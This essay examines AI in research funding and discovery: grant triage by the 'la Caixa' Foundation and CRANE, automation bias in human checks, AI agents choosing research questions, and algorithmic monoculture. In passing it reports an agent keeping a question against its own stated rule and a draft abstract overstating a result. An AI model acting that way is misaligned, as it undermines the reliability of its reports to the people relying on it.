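A maker who suspects engagement capture can ask viewers whether they want more videos like the one they just watched. Milli and colleagues tried something similar. They ranked about twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated preference and kept the top ten. These selections were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

Stated preferences have their own bias, though. The selection was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, while attacks on that side remained about as common. A commentator who asked her fans what they wanted might therefore get an agenda that was less angry but also challenged them less.

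Surveys need not be bad for business. At a workshop on ranking, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already predict people's survey answers and use the predictions to rank content, and that this can bring users back more often. But survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because there are far fewer of them.

None of these works tests whether surveying viewers protects a maker from engagement capture. A small channel can use a survey to check for a large gap between what its viewers watch and what they want, but will probably miss a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations between two kinds of video, the size of the gap for political tweets, a maker would need about 480 answers for each kind. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take only about 63 answers for each kind.

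## Letting a model turn grant applications away

If a model screens out a researcher's grant application, she may have to wait a year for the next call, whereas a video maker who gets bad advice can try something else next week. The researcher may also never learn what the reviewers would have thought of her idea. Unlike advice on a creator's dashboard, triage is chosen by the funder, while most of the harm from its mistakes falls on the applicant.

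Funders are turning to AI because they have more applications than they can comfortably read. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that some funders receive more than 100 proposals for every award.

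### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity based in Barcelona, funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. Its 2025 call awarded up to €1 million each to 34 projects ("la Caixa" Foundation, *34 biomedical research projects with potential social impact receive 26 million*, 2025). Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues give the fullest account of its screening in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024). They are foundation staff and contractors who worked on the system, but they are frank about its faults.

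The foundation trained three language models on the full texts of proposals from earlier calls and their reviewers' scores, which ranged from 1 to 8. It sorted the proposals into three classes by score. For the 2023 call, proposals below 5.54 were in the bottom class and those above 6.19 were in the top class. Each model predicts a new proposal's class from its text, without the applicants' personal details or institutions.

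The foundation flags a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the bottom class. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because two of the three are versions of the same model, BioLinkBERT, and all three were trained on the same scores. In 2022, at least one model flagged 216 of the 546 proposals, at least two flagged 160, and all three flagged 116, so each model flagged 30% on average. If their choices had been unrelated, all three would have agreed on only about 15 proposals. They may agree so often because they detect the same real weaknesses or because they make the same mistakes, and requiring a unanimous vote does not prevent mistakes that all three make.

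Two "eligibility reviewers", who have served on the call's earlier selection committees, then look at every proposal the models flag. If either of them has a reasonable doubt about removing a proposal, it goes to full review with the rest. The foundation also considers this step a legal requirement, because European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

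| Call | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Reinstated by reviewers | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 (21%) | 30 (26% of those flagged) | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 (20%) | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 (17%) | 46 (38%) | 76 |

Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the 2025 figures for flags and reinstatements, and the foundation's CaixaResearch page, *Results of the Call*, confirms the 76 removals. The 638 remaining proposals each went to at least three experts, who chose 91 for interview.

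The foundation plans to retrain the models every year, counting proposals removed at screening as examples of the bottom class even though they never get a score. The models would then learn partly from their own earlier flags, so if two reviewers missed a mistaken flag one year, the models could be more likely to repeat the mistake the next.

### What the screening caught and missed

In 2022, the foundation ran the screening as a hidden trial beside its normal process. Every proposal still got a full review, including the 86 that the screening would have removed. One of those 86 won funding. The call's success rate was roughly 5%, so removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about four winners. The screening probably did better than chance, but one loss in one year is too little evidence to say by how much.

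The people checking the flags did less well than the models in that trial. None of the 30 proposals they reinstated reached an interview, and they failed to reinstate the one flagged proposal that later won funding. They also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and would have removed one that later won funding. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, both winners looked very different from what usually succeeds in the call. The full reviewers had disagreed about the flagged winner because some thought its impact would be too local.

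In 2023, when the screening was in real use, one of the 35 reinstated proposals reached an interview and none won. Over the two years, reviewers reinstated 65 proposals and the foundation funded none, although about three would have won at the usual rate. This is fairly good evidence that flagged proposals are less likely to win funding. But the foundation can no longer check the proposals it removes, because nobody reviews them in full.

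The savings are modest. Removing 76 proposals in 2025 spared the experts at least 228 full reviews, but required 244 quick checks if both reviewers looked at all 122. Many of the evaluators doubted that this was worthwhile in a programme of this size. The foundation replied that a quick check takes far less effort than a review, and that larger programmes could use the same method. It couldn't extend the method to its own innovation programme, because that programme had too few past proposals and had changed their format and criteria too much.

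A more serious worry is that the models may flag a good project for being unusual, because they have no criteria of their own and only compare a proposal statistically with earlier ones. The foundation tells its reviewers this and relies on them to notice when it happens. The essay *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a related problem that exists without AI. A researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a small language has no dataset, no agreed measures and no partners. A rival who studies an English-language system has all three, and a panel can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible. If panels keep making that choice, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A model trained on those panels' scores could apply the same preference before any panel meets.

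The evaluators also feared that the models would pick up the prejudices of earlier reviewers. The foundation had looked for gender and geographical bias in its past evaluations and found no evidence. In 2025, the screening removed 12.0% of the proposals led by women and 9.4% of those led by men, a gap that chance could easily produce. A larger gap appeared in the later stages, run by people, who funded 8 of the 278 remaining proposals led by women and 26 of the 358 led by men. The counts alone can't explain this gap, and they don't match the success rates printed beside them, 4.7% for women and 5.0% for men.

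Applicants could not contest a removal or revise and resubmit the proposal when Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote their account. They called this the major concern because the reviewers who confirm a removal have read the proposal only superficially.

### The half that nobody read

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that AI had rejected half of the proposals in a British cybersecurity call before any person read them. The funder was CRANE, a research network financed by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI. Ten days later, after a backlash from academics, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

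Applicants had received some warning. In June, CRANE (2026) published a call document, apparently for this call, which said the network might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could easily conclude that a person would read her proposal. The document did not say that the initial assessment could end in rejection, and it described no way to appeal.

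The call offered about £580,000, enough for roughly a dozen grants at the maximum of £50,000 per project. Proposals for the largest grants could run to 4,000 words. Each member of the network could lead only one proposal, and "speculative and adventurous proposals", which a model might misjudge, were welcome. This was the main call of the network's first phase, so CRANE probably had few past decisions of its own on which to test a tool.

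| | "la Caixa" Foundation, 2025 | CRANE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals the AI set aside | 17% | About half |
| People who looked at them before rejection | Two experienced reviewers | None |
| Share rejected at this stage | 11% | About half |
| Remedy | No appeal when the foundation described the system in 2024 | New review of all applications, after protests |

CRANE's promise to start again is a fuller remedy than the foundation's applicants had in 2024, but CRANE made it only because the rejections became public. Starting again also means that the tool saves no work, since people now have to assess all the applications it was meant to spare them.

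### How many good proposals a triage loses

A hypothetical example shows how much the size of the cut matters. A funder receives 700 applications, and a full panel would fund the top 5%, or 35 of them. An AI adviser also scores every application, and its scores correlate with the panel's at ρ = 0.26. Both sets of scores follow a standard normal distribution.

Take an application that the panel would score at v. The adviser's score for it is on average ρv, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) around that. If the funder removes every application that the adviser scores below a cutoff c, the chance of removing this one is

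Q((ρv − c) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Q is again the share of a normal distribution above a value. The 35 applications that the panel would fund have an average panel score of 2.06. Removing the bottom half puts the cutoff at 0, and the chance of losing a typical one of the 35 is Q(0.56), or 29%. The funder therefore loses about 10 of them. Flagging only the bottom 17%, about 119 applications, puts the cutoff at −0.95. The chance falls to about 6%, so the flags catch about 2 of the 35, and a human check may still rescue those.

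| Correlation with the panel | Of the 35, lost by cutting the bottom half | Of the 35, caught by flagging the bottom 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 17.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.17 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.26 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The example doesn't estimate either funder's actual tool. The rows for 0.26 and 0.17 use results from Thelwall and colleagues, whose best-performing model had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers and 0.17 with panel members. Its correlation with individual panellists was 0.14, while the panellists' correlation with each other was 0.38. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that such scores are too weak to replace experts at the final stage but might help to identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The table supports quick rejection only for a small cut.

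The funder that cuts half the applications still awards 35 grants, because it gives the ten freed grants to the next-best remaining applications. Its winners' average panel score drops only from 2.06 to 1.93, although ten applicants lose a grant they would otherwise have won. Some of those ten would also have lost with a different panel, since panels disagree so much.

If each application gets three reviews, cutting half the applications would save 1,050 reviews. Flagging 17% of applications and reinstating 38% of those flagged, as the "la Caixa" Foundation did in 2025, would save about 220 reviews and require about 240 quick checks. A cut like CRANE's is tempting because it saves more reviews.

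### Why a human check can become a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation after examining the case less closely than one would without it. If the people checking a triage tool's rejections have this bias, the tool in effect makes the decisions, even though the funder can truthfully say that a person approved every rejection.

At a workshop after the 2022 trial, the foundation's reviewers said that knowing an algorithm had already discarded a proposal might stop them from approaching it neutrally. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that reviewers have an incentive to agree with the algorithm, because they then avoid justifying their own judgement.

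Agreeing with the model is also nearly always correct. In the example, about 2 of the 119 flagged applications deserve a grant. A reviewer who confirmed every flag without reading anything would be right about 98% of the time, so accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a reviewer is doing the job. A careful reviewer would have to read about 55 weak applications for each one worth funding, and would seldom find out when she had missed one.

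A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has probability h of spotting a fundable application among those the model rejected, and either can reinstate it. If they make mistakes independently, both miss it with probability (1 − h)². With h = 0.5, they miss a quarter of fundable applications, and the funder in the example loses about half a project. If automation bias lowers h to 0.2, they miss 64%, and the funder loses about 1.4 projects. Reviewers who have sat on the same committees may well miss the same unusual project, in which case the second review helps less than this calculation implies.

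The foundation tries to counter the bias by telling reviewers that reinstating a poor proposal only wastes a few experts' time, while removing a good one may lose a valuable project. Its reviewers suggested that they not be told the proposals were candidates for removal. The foundation rejected this because they would then have to read each proposal in full, which would eliminate the saving in work.

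The 38% reversal rate in 2025 makes it unlikely that the foundation's reviewers approve the model's rejections without checking them, but it doesn't show whether they reinstate the right proposals. Reinstating 38% of the flagged applications at random would, on average, recover fewer than one of the two fundable ones in the example. It is also unclear whether automation bias caused the miss in 2022, since the reviewers also wanted to remove a winner that no model had flagged. Haste, or a shared idea of what a good proposal looks like, would explain both mistakes.

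A funder could test the check directly by mixing strong proposals, such as past winners in the same format, into the pile and counting how many the reviewers reinstate. The 13 unflagged proposals in the foundation's trial were a small version of this, though the reviewers knew the pile contained some. Estimating how often reviewers miss a good proposal would take many more than 13. The funder could also send a random sample of the rejected proposals to full review.

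### Checking the rules and finding people who never applied

AI can also do the narrower job of eligibility screening, or checking that an application meets the published rules. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social ventures, is working with Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and the French business school ESSEC on how AI could help with growing numbers of proposals. Wagh and Hanna argue in *The Future of Grant-Making* that adding reviewers or lengthening review periods is not sustainable for funders with few staff.

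It is safer to have a tool check eligibility rules than judge merit, because an applicant can dispute a mistake about the rules. She can use her organisation's address to show that the tool got its country wrong, but she has no comparable evidence against a predicted low score. It is easy to label a merit judgement as an eligibility check. CaixaResearch lists its 76 removals under "content eligibility", although all 714 proposals had met the formal requirements and the models were predicting how reviewers would score them.

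A team at Imperial College London has used AI to offer money to researchers who hadn't applied for it. *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*, an article in Science, describes how Joanna Sadler, a chemist at the University of Edinburgh, received an unexpected email offering her £35,000 with no conditions. Imperial's Climate Solutions Catalyst had built a tool to find climate research that was close to commercial use, and the tool had selected her work on bacteria that turn disposable cutlery into acetone, an industrial solvent now made from fossil fuels.

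Finding researchers through their data spares them the work of applying and can reach those who would never have tried. But its mistakes are even harder to see than those of triage, because a researcher whom Imperial's tool misses has no reason to think that anyone considered her, whereas a rejected applicant at least knows that she applied. Such a tool can also find only people whose work appears in its data, which puts someone with a good idea and no results yet at a disadvantage.

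### What funders allow and plan

Most funders' rules so far concern the individual reviewer who might paste a proposal into a chatbot. By 2023, the NIH and the Australian Research Council had banned generative AI from peer review, citing confidentiality, factual errors and bias. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *AI guidelines for reviewers* let reviewers use AI for support as long as it doesn't replace their own judgement and proposals stay confidential. In Britain, under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, penalties for research misconduct involving generative AI range from rejecting an application to indefinitely barring someone from applying.

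Such rules are hard to enforce if nobody records when reviewers use AI. In October 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the European Commission to strengthen accountability for the use of AI by the outside experts who evaluate projects (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026).

*Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on responsible uses of AI and machine learning in research funding, makes recommendations for shared practice and suggests directions for experiments. Only one of its five case studies, on the "la Caixa" Foundation, is about scoring proposals before review, so a funder considering triage has few other funders to learn from. The other four cover matching reviewers to proposals, finding the outputs of funded research, assessing research's effects on society, and judging the quality of journal articles.

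UKRI announced eight changes to its grant assessment on 10 September 2026, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. One is to test an initial triage in which its own staff could reject applications outright. Another is to explore AI-assisted assessment, beginning with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. Neither measure would have AI reject live applications, and UKRI's chief executive promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". CRANE, which UKRI funds, had planned to tell its applicants the outcome by 11 September.

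Some of UKRI's other measures reduce the number of proposals instead of sorting them faster. UKRI will limit applications to some calls, as it did when it let each research organisation lead only one bid for a doctoral training award. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes two hazards of this approach from an earlier review of the evidence. Universities take on the work of choosing which bids go forward, and anecdotal reports suggest they are less experienced at it. A limit on applications may therefore move the triage into universities, where the funder can't see it.

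UKRI has also paid for a 12-month study that tests AI on past funded and unfunded applications. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* lists four roles the researchers planned to test: removing low-quality proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria such as originality. They planned to measure the effects on consistency, speed and workload. These trials can show how often AI would have rejected a project that UKRI funded, which is the figure CRANE needed before it removed half of its applicants.

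## Letting an AI agent pick the research question

A triage tool sorts questions that people have already written. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that can search the web and run code for hours by itself, can also write the question and carry out the study. It may finish the work before anyone has compared the question with others, so whoever starts the agent should know how much they are delegating to it.

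*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions that reports of automated science tend to combine: setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and choosing which results to show.

### Who made the three decisions

The AI Scientist, first described in 2024, produces machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript. Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses to scientists. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics papers written by an internal model. In all three cases, people still made at least two of the decisions.

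| | Area | Question | Results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People named a subfield of machine learning | The system | People picked the most promising output |
| AI co-scientist | Scientists set a research goal | The system, which ranks its own hypotheses for that goal | People |
| OpenAI's mathematics papers | OpenAI | OpenAI, from known open problems | OpenAI, which also gave the number of problems tried |
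| Fujimura's five runs | A person, in one or two sentences | The agent | Nobody, because Fujimura reports every run |

Choosing which outputs to submit affects how impressive a system looks. In 2025, one of three papers by the second version of The AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, but the system's developers had selected the submissions. If a system had a 10% chance of writing an acceptable paper on each run, someone who ran it 20 times and showed only the best result would have an 88% chance of showing an acceptable one.

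General labels for autonomy can hide the choices people made. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems that work autonomously from problem formulation to manuscript as "Scientist". A reader can't tell from that label whether a person set the subfield or threw away the bad papers.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't explain who picked the problems or how.

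Because OpenAI gave the number of attempts, readers can calculate a success rate. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, which is about 6% of the 4,000. Readers couldn't calculate one for OpenAI's earlier release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

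Choosing problems well matters less when attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. At that cost, a company can try a large share of a field's recorded problems instead of choosing among them, but it still has to choose which results people should spend time reading. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, on a list that reflects AI models' assessments of importance.

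### One sentence can change the topic

Fujimura gave the agent more freedom. The system is an ordinary coding agent with written instructions, which Fujimura revised over 13 development runs. The few words in the instructions about the research area seemed to matter most.

| What the instructions said about the area | Run | What the agent proposed | What it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 questions, both in mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
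| Computer science, with problems of the AI era welcome | 4 | 9 of 16 about AI or AI tools | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| Computer science, for future research agents to read | 6 | 16 of 19 about AI models or research practice | Whether results that support a hypothesis make AI agents check less |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners to read | 9 | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Document retrieval |
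| No field, but a hint about societal problems and open data | 11 | 14 of 15 about society | Monitoring drinking water for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals |

Fujimura describes these as observations because other instructions also changed, and sometimes the model did too. Runs 9 and 11 are the cleanest comparison because they used the same model and environment, but run 11's instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to draw topics from its own resource limits.

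Fujimura had added that warning because of run 10. Seven of its 15 questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, which matched the kinds of constraint in the run's instructions. The agent seems to have assumed that computer science as a whole faced the constraints it was working under.

Run 10 also repeated seven of run 9's questions, although neither run had access to the other. Both used the same model and nearly the same instructions about the area and how to select a question, so asking the same agent again may produce much the same list. Changing the model led to different questions. In run 13, Claude Opus 5.5 built 14 of its 15 questions around Japanese institutions and data, which an OpenAI model given the same area had not used at all. The instructions were in Japanese at that stage. Both models still wrote almost entirely about societal problems.

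### How the agent scores its own questions

The final version of the system chooses a question in six steps:

1. The agent writes down the first three questions that occur to it. It can keep them, but can give them at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later and restates each as a general capability. It then looks outside computer science for people who couldn't make some judgement without that capability, and writes at least twelve questions.
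3. It checks whether each question really needs the capability, whether anyone has already tried it on the problem, and whether the answer simply follows from definitions or from how the data arose. It also checks for public records that can confirm any AI judgements, for access to the technology, and for a decision that would change with the answer.
4. It looks for earlier work on the best five questions and briefly tries out the best three. It then scores every question from 1 to 5 on impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification.
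5. It sends the best five, without their scores, to a different model for criticism and decides which points to accept.
6. It picks the question with the highest total of five of the scores:

total = impact + novelty + non-obviousness + generality + unpredictability

Totals run from 5 to 25, and one of the three obvious questions can reach at most 22. Feasibility and strength of verification don't count towards the total, but if a question scores 2 or less for feasibility, the agent has to narrow it and score it again.

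All seven scores and the answers to the six checks are the agent's own opinion. It records a reason for each, but the software doesn't enforce the rules. In one run, the agent kept a question even though it had written in its notes that the mathematics could have been done before 2024.

The criticism in the fifth step comes from another model, which raised 119 points over the five reported runs. The agent accepted 89 of them at least in part, and these improved what it compared and measured but never changed which question it chose. Such a change was unlikely because the instructions forbid the agent from accepting or rejecting a question based on the critic's rankings.

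### What the agent chose in five runs

Fujimura then froze the instructions and reported five runs in a row. One was a pilot that the original plan excluded, but Fujimura decided to count it after seeing three of the later results. Nobody gave the agent any research advice. The agent took 33 to 72 minutes to settle on a question and 6.5 to 11.7 working hours to produce a first draft.

The agent wrote 77 questions, all about society or the environment. Four of the five it chose used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to summarise a year of satellite images of a place.

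| Question | Main answer |
|---|---|
| Can satellite embeddings pick out changes in tree cover over a year? | The corrections it tried did not consistently help |
| What do forecasts for single places reveal about the chance that several get too hot together? | Not much, unless forecasters publish extra figures |
| How should surveyors sample places to track crop diversity in Switzerland? | Going back to the same places beat picking new ones, but assuming no change did better still |
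| Does the choice of training points help in mapping small wetlands? | Yes in the planned test, but the gain did not carry over reliably to other areas |
| Do satellite embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water patterns? | Not established, since scrambled embeddings had about as much effect |

The studies were competently done. A reviewing agent reran the analysis in each first draft and got the same numbers, and it objected mainly to how the drafts interpreted the results. For example, the abstract of the draft on matching wetlands reported an improvement without allowing for the scrambled data. The agent corrected this after the review.

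Two other AI models then gave the papers average overall scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They scored the papers well for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) and lower for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design, although the agent had chosen its questions partly because their answers seemed hard to predict. No person has yet evaluated the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted Fujimura's account from the records. Still, the ratings fit Fujimura's conclusion that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters.

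### Why agents settle on open data and quick checks

The five papers all measure agreement with published labels or forecasts, not what happened to a forest, a wetland or a person in a heatwave. The agent's checks can explain this, because they eliminate any question without public records to confirm the answer, however important it is. Feasibility isn't part of the total score, so the scores don't account for the pattern. In the last run, the agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, on whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't access the model.

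Time limits also push the agent toward questions it can answer with existing data. It had 12 hours for its draft and could run two experiments at once, each lasting up to half an hour, so it could fit in at most 48 full-length experiments. That schedule leaves plenty of time to analyze existing data but rules out a season of fieldwork. The pool of suitable data also turned out to be small. The agent listed the same set of satellite embeddings in all five runs, and its last two studies used the same American wetland inventory.

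Optimizing a single metric also tends to keep agents close to familiar ideas. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a program called autoresearch, in which an agent changes some code, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if the metric improves. Without outside direction, this loop tends to settle into making small refinements to its current best version. It would never reach an idea that needs three changes if the first two make the metric worse, because it would discard the first. The paper proposes a system that refers every choice of direction to a program that encodes one researcher's taste.

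If such an agent rejects a question only for lack of data, the laboratory using it can learn where collecting data would open up new work. Fujimura's agent records its reasons for discarding questions, so a laboratory can find these cases.

### When good data leads people away from better options

Available data can also narrow the search when people choose for themselves. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) names this problem after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is there.

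In their model, people choose among projects twice. After the first round, everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth, and any number of people can share a project without reducing its value. One of their examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unexplored one is worth 3.6 on average.

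If nobody has any data, the five people spread out, try every project and then all move to the best one. The chance that it is worth 15 is 0.672, and the chance that it is worth 6 is 0.160, so each person expects

3.6 + (0.672 × 15) + (0.160 × 6) = 14.6

Now suppose a database correctly shows that one project is worth 6. Anyone who takes it twice gets 12. Someone who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first round and 6 + (0.2 × 9) = 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total. Nobody explores, so everyone gets 12 and nobody finds a project worth 15. One person who explored would have added 1.8 to the expected total of each of the other four, but lost an expected 0.6. The group would have done better if the database had shown a worthless project instead, because each person would then have expected 13.5.

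Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people in Vienna, who played in groups of five and searched five mountains for gems. When the players could see a gem of medium value at the start, the share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. Their chance of finding the best gem fell by 56% and their earnings by about 5%. Seeing a low-value gem made no significant difference, and seeing the best gem helped a lot. The effect of seeing a medium-value gem was weaker when a gem became worthless if too many players chose its mountain, and it disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain.

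The same thing seems to happen in genetics. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where early studies had found a moderately promising gene than for diseases with only weak early leads. For Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, a 1982 study drew attention to one gene, and researchers did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, a colon disease, were weak. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

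Fujimura's agents, by contrast, narrowed their search because they shared a model and a set of checks. They couldn't see each other's results, so none was waiting for another to explore. This kind of narrowing should be easier to fix, since a laboratory that runs twenty agents can give each one a different area, whereas twenty separate laboratories would need some reward for whoever explores first.

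### Choosing by expected surprise

An agent could instead pick the question whose answer it expects to change its beliefs the most. Suppose it thinks a hypothesis is true with probability p and can run a decisive test. If the hypothesis turns out to be true, the surprise is log₂(1/p), and if it turns out to be false, the surprise is log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by its probability gives

expected surprise = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

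Expected surprise is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0.08 when p is 0.99. An agent that picks the study with the highest expected surprise avoids studies whose answers it can already guess. Unlike a model trained to predict citations, it has no reason to prefer popular subjects. It would also choose any unexplored question over one whose answer is already known, because a known answer has an expected surprise of zero.

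However, the agent would leave the best gem for the same reason. The rule also gives little weight to long shots, since a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true scores 0.08 as well, even if it would transform a field. A fair coin toss gets the highest possible score. The rule therefore needs some judgement of importance as well as surprise, which brings back the problem of finding a proxy.

It also matters whose beliefs the agent uses. A model with little knowledge of a subject will rate settled results as surprising, so it needs to search earlier work carefully before it starts. Fujimura's unpredictability score is a cruder version of the idea. We can't tell from the five runs whether the score helped, because the agent used it in all of them.

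### Results that people had not thought to seek

The best argument for letting agents choose is that people overlook things too. One of OpenAI's October papers is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, and other papers already build on this result. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

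Mathematicians might never have aimed for that halfway point. But it is hard to tell how much the model chose its own aims, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Anthropic's use of its Claude model to search for weaknesses in cryptography is closer to an agent choosing for itself. According to Willison, the company spent $100,000 on the search and told the model in its prompts that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The model had some freedom over where to look, and it found weaknesses. However, people chose the area and stepped in to steer the model away from easy targets.

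The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, partly on the grounds that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all his bizarre new identities. This is a good reply to the idea that research needs an invitation, but Ramanujan found his own identities, whereas OpenAI's model worked on problems that OpenAI had given it. The comparison would fit an agent that chose its own question and produced something mathematicians then took up, but none of these cases from 2026 clearly did both.

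## Checking whether everyone's choices grow alike

The repeated candidates in Fujimura's runs suggest that two laboratories that ask the same agent for a research question may get much the same list. Neither has an obvious reason to complain, since each may have received a better question than it would have thought of alone. Any harm would fall on people who wanted the other questions answered.

### How better advice can lead to worse choices overall

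In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show how this can happen, using a model in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of ranking error that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

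φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and a larger φ means greater accuracy. Let the recruiters have φ = 2, so each puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. Let the algorithm have φ = 2.2, which raises this to 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
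| Its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it and each gets 1.239, less than the 1.241 each would have got if both had kept their recruiters. The loss comes from whichever firm hires second. With a shared ranking, that firm takes the runner-up on a list that may be wrong, while its own recruiter might notice a strong candidate the first firm overlooked. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the algorithm and 11.6% with separate recruiters.

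The loss here is tiny, and a slightly better algorithm removes it. At φ = 2.25, sharing gives each firm 1.244. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in an example with a different kind of error. Under one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if every firm picks its source of advice selfishly, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible assignment of advice to firms. This holds for any number of firms and sources, provided each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without some such condition, the loss has no limit. The proof compares the two sets of hires. If rivals have already hired people who account for half the value of the best assignment, the total includes that half. Otherwise,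 firms could have reached at least half the value by switching advice, and since none wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

### Ten laboratories and five approaches

If two firms want to hire the same candidate, one of them has to hire somebody else, but ten laboratories can all choose the same approach to a problem.

Suppose there are five approaches, with chances of working of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and that whether one works tells us nothing about the others. If all ten laboratories follow one adviser to the best approach, the chance that anybody solves the problem is 30%. If two laboratories take each approach, the chance is

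1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90) = 0.68

The adviser is right that the first approach is the best single choice, but the tenth laboratory to take it adds nothing.

This calculation assumes that one laboratory is enough to find out whether an approach works. Often it isn't, because an experiment can fail through bad luck or poor technique even when the idea is sound. In the next table, each laboratory that tries a workable approach succeeds only some of the time, independently of the others.

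| Chance that one laboratory succeeds if the approach is workable | All ten on the best approach | Two on each approach |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 30% | 56% |
| 20% | 27% | 31% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |

Crowding onto the best approach can be right when a single attempt proves little. Spreading out also helps less if all five approaches depend on the same doubtful idea. Someone who finds that choices have grown alike therefore still has to ask whether the problem needed many attempts.

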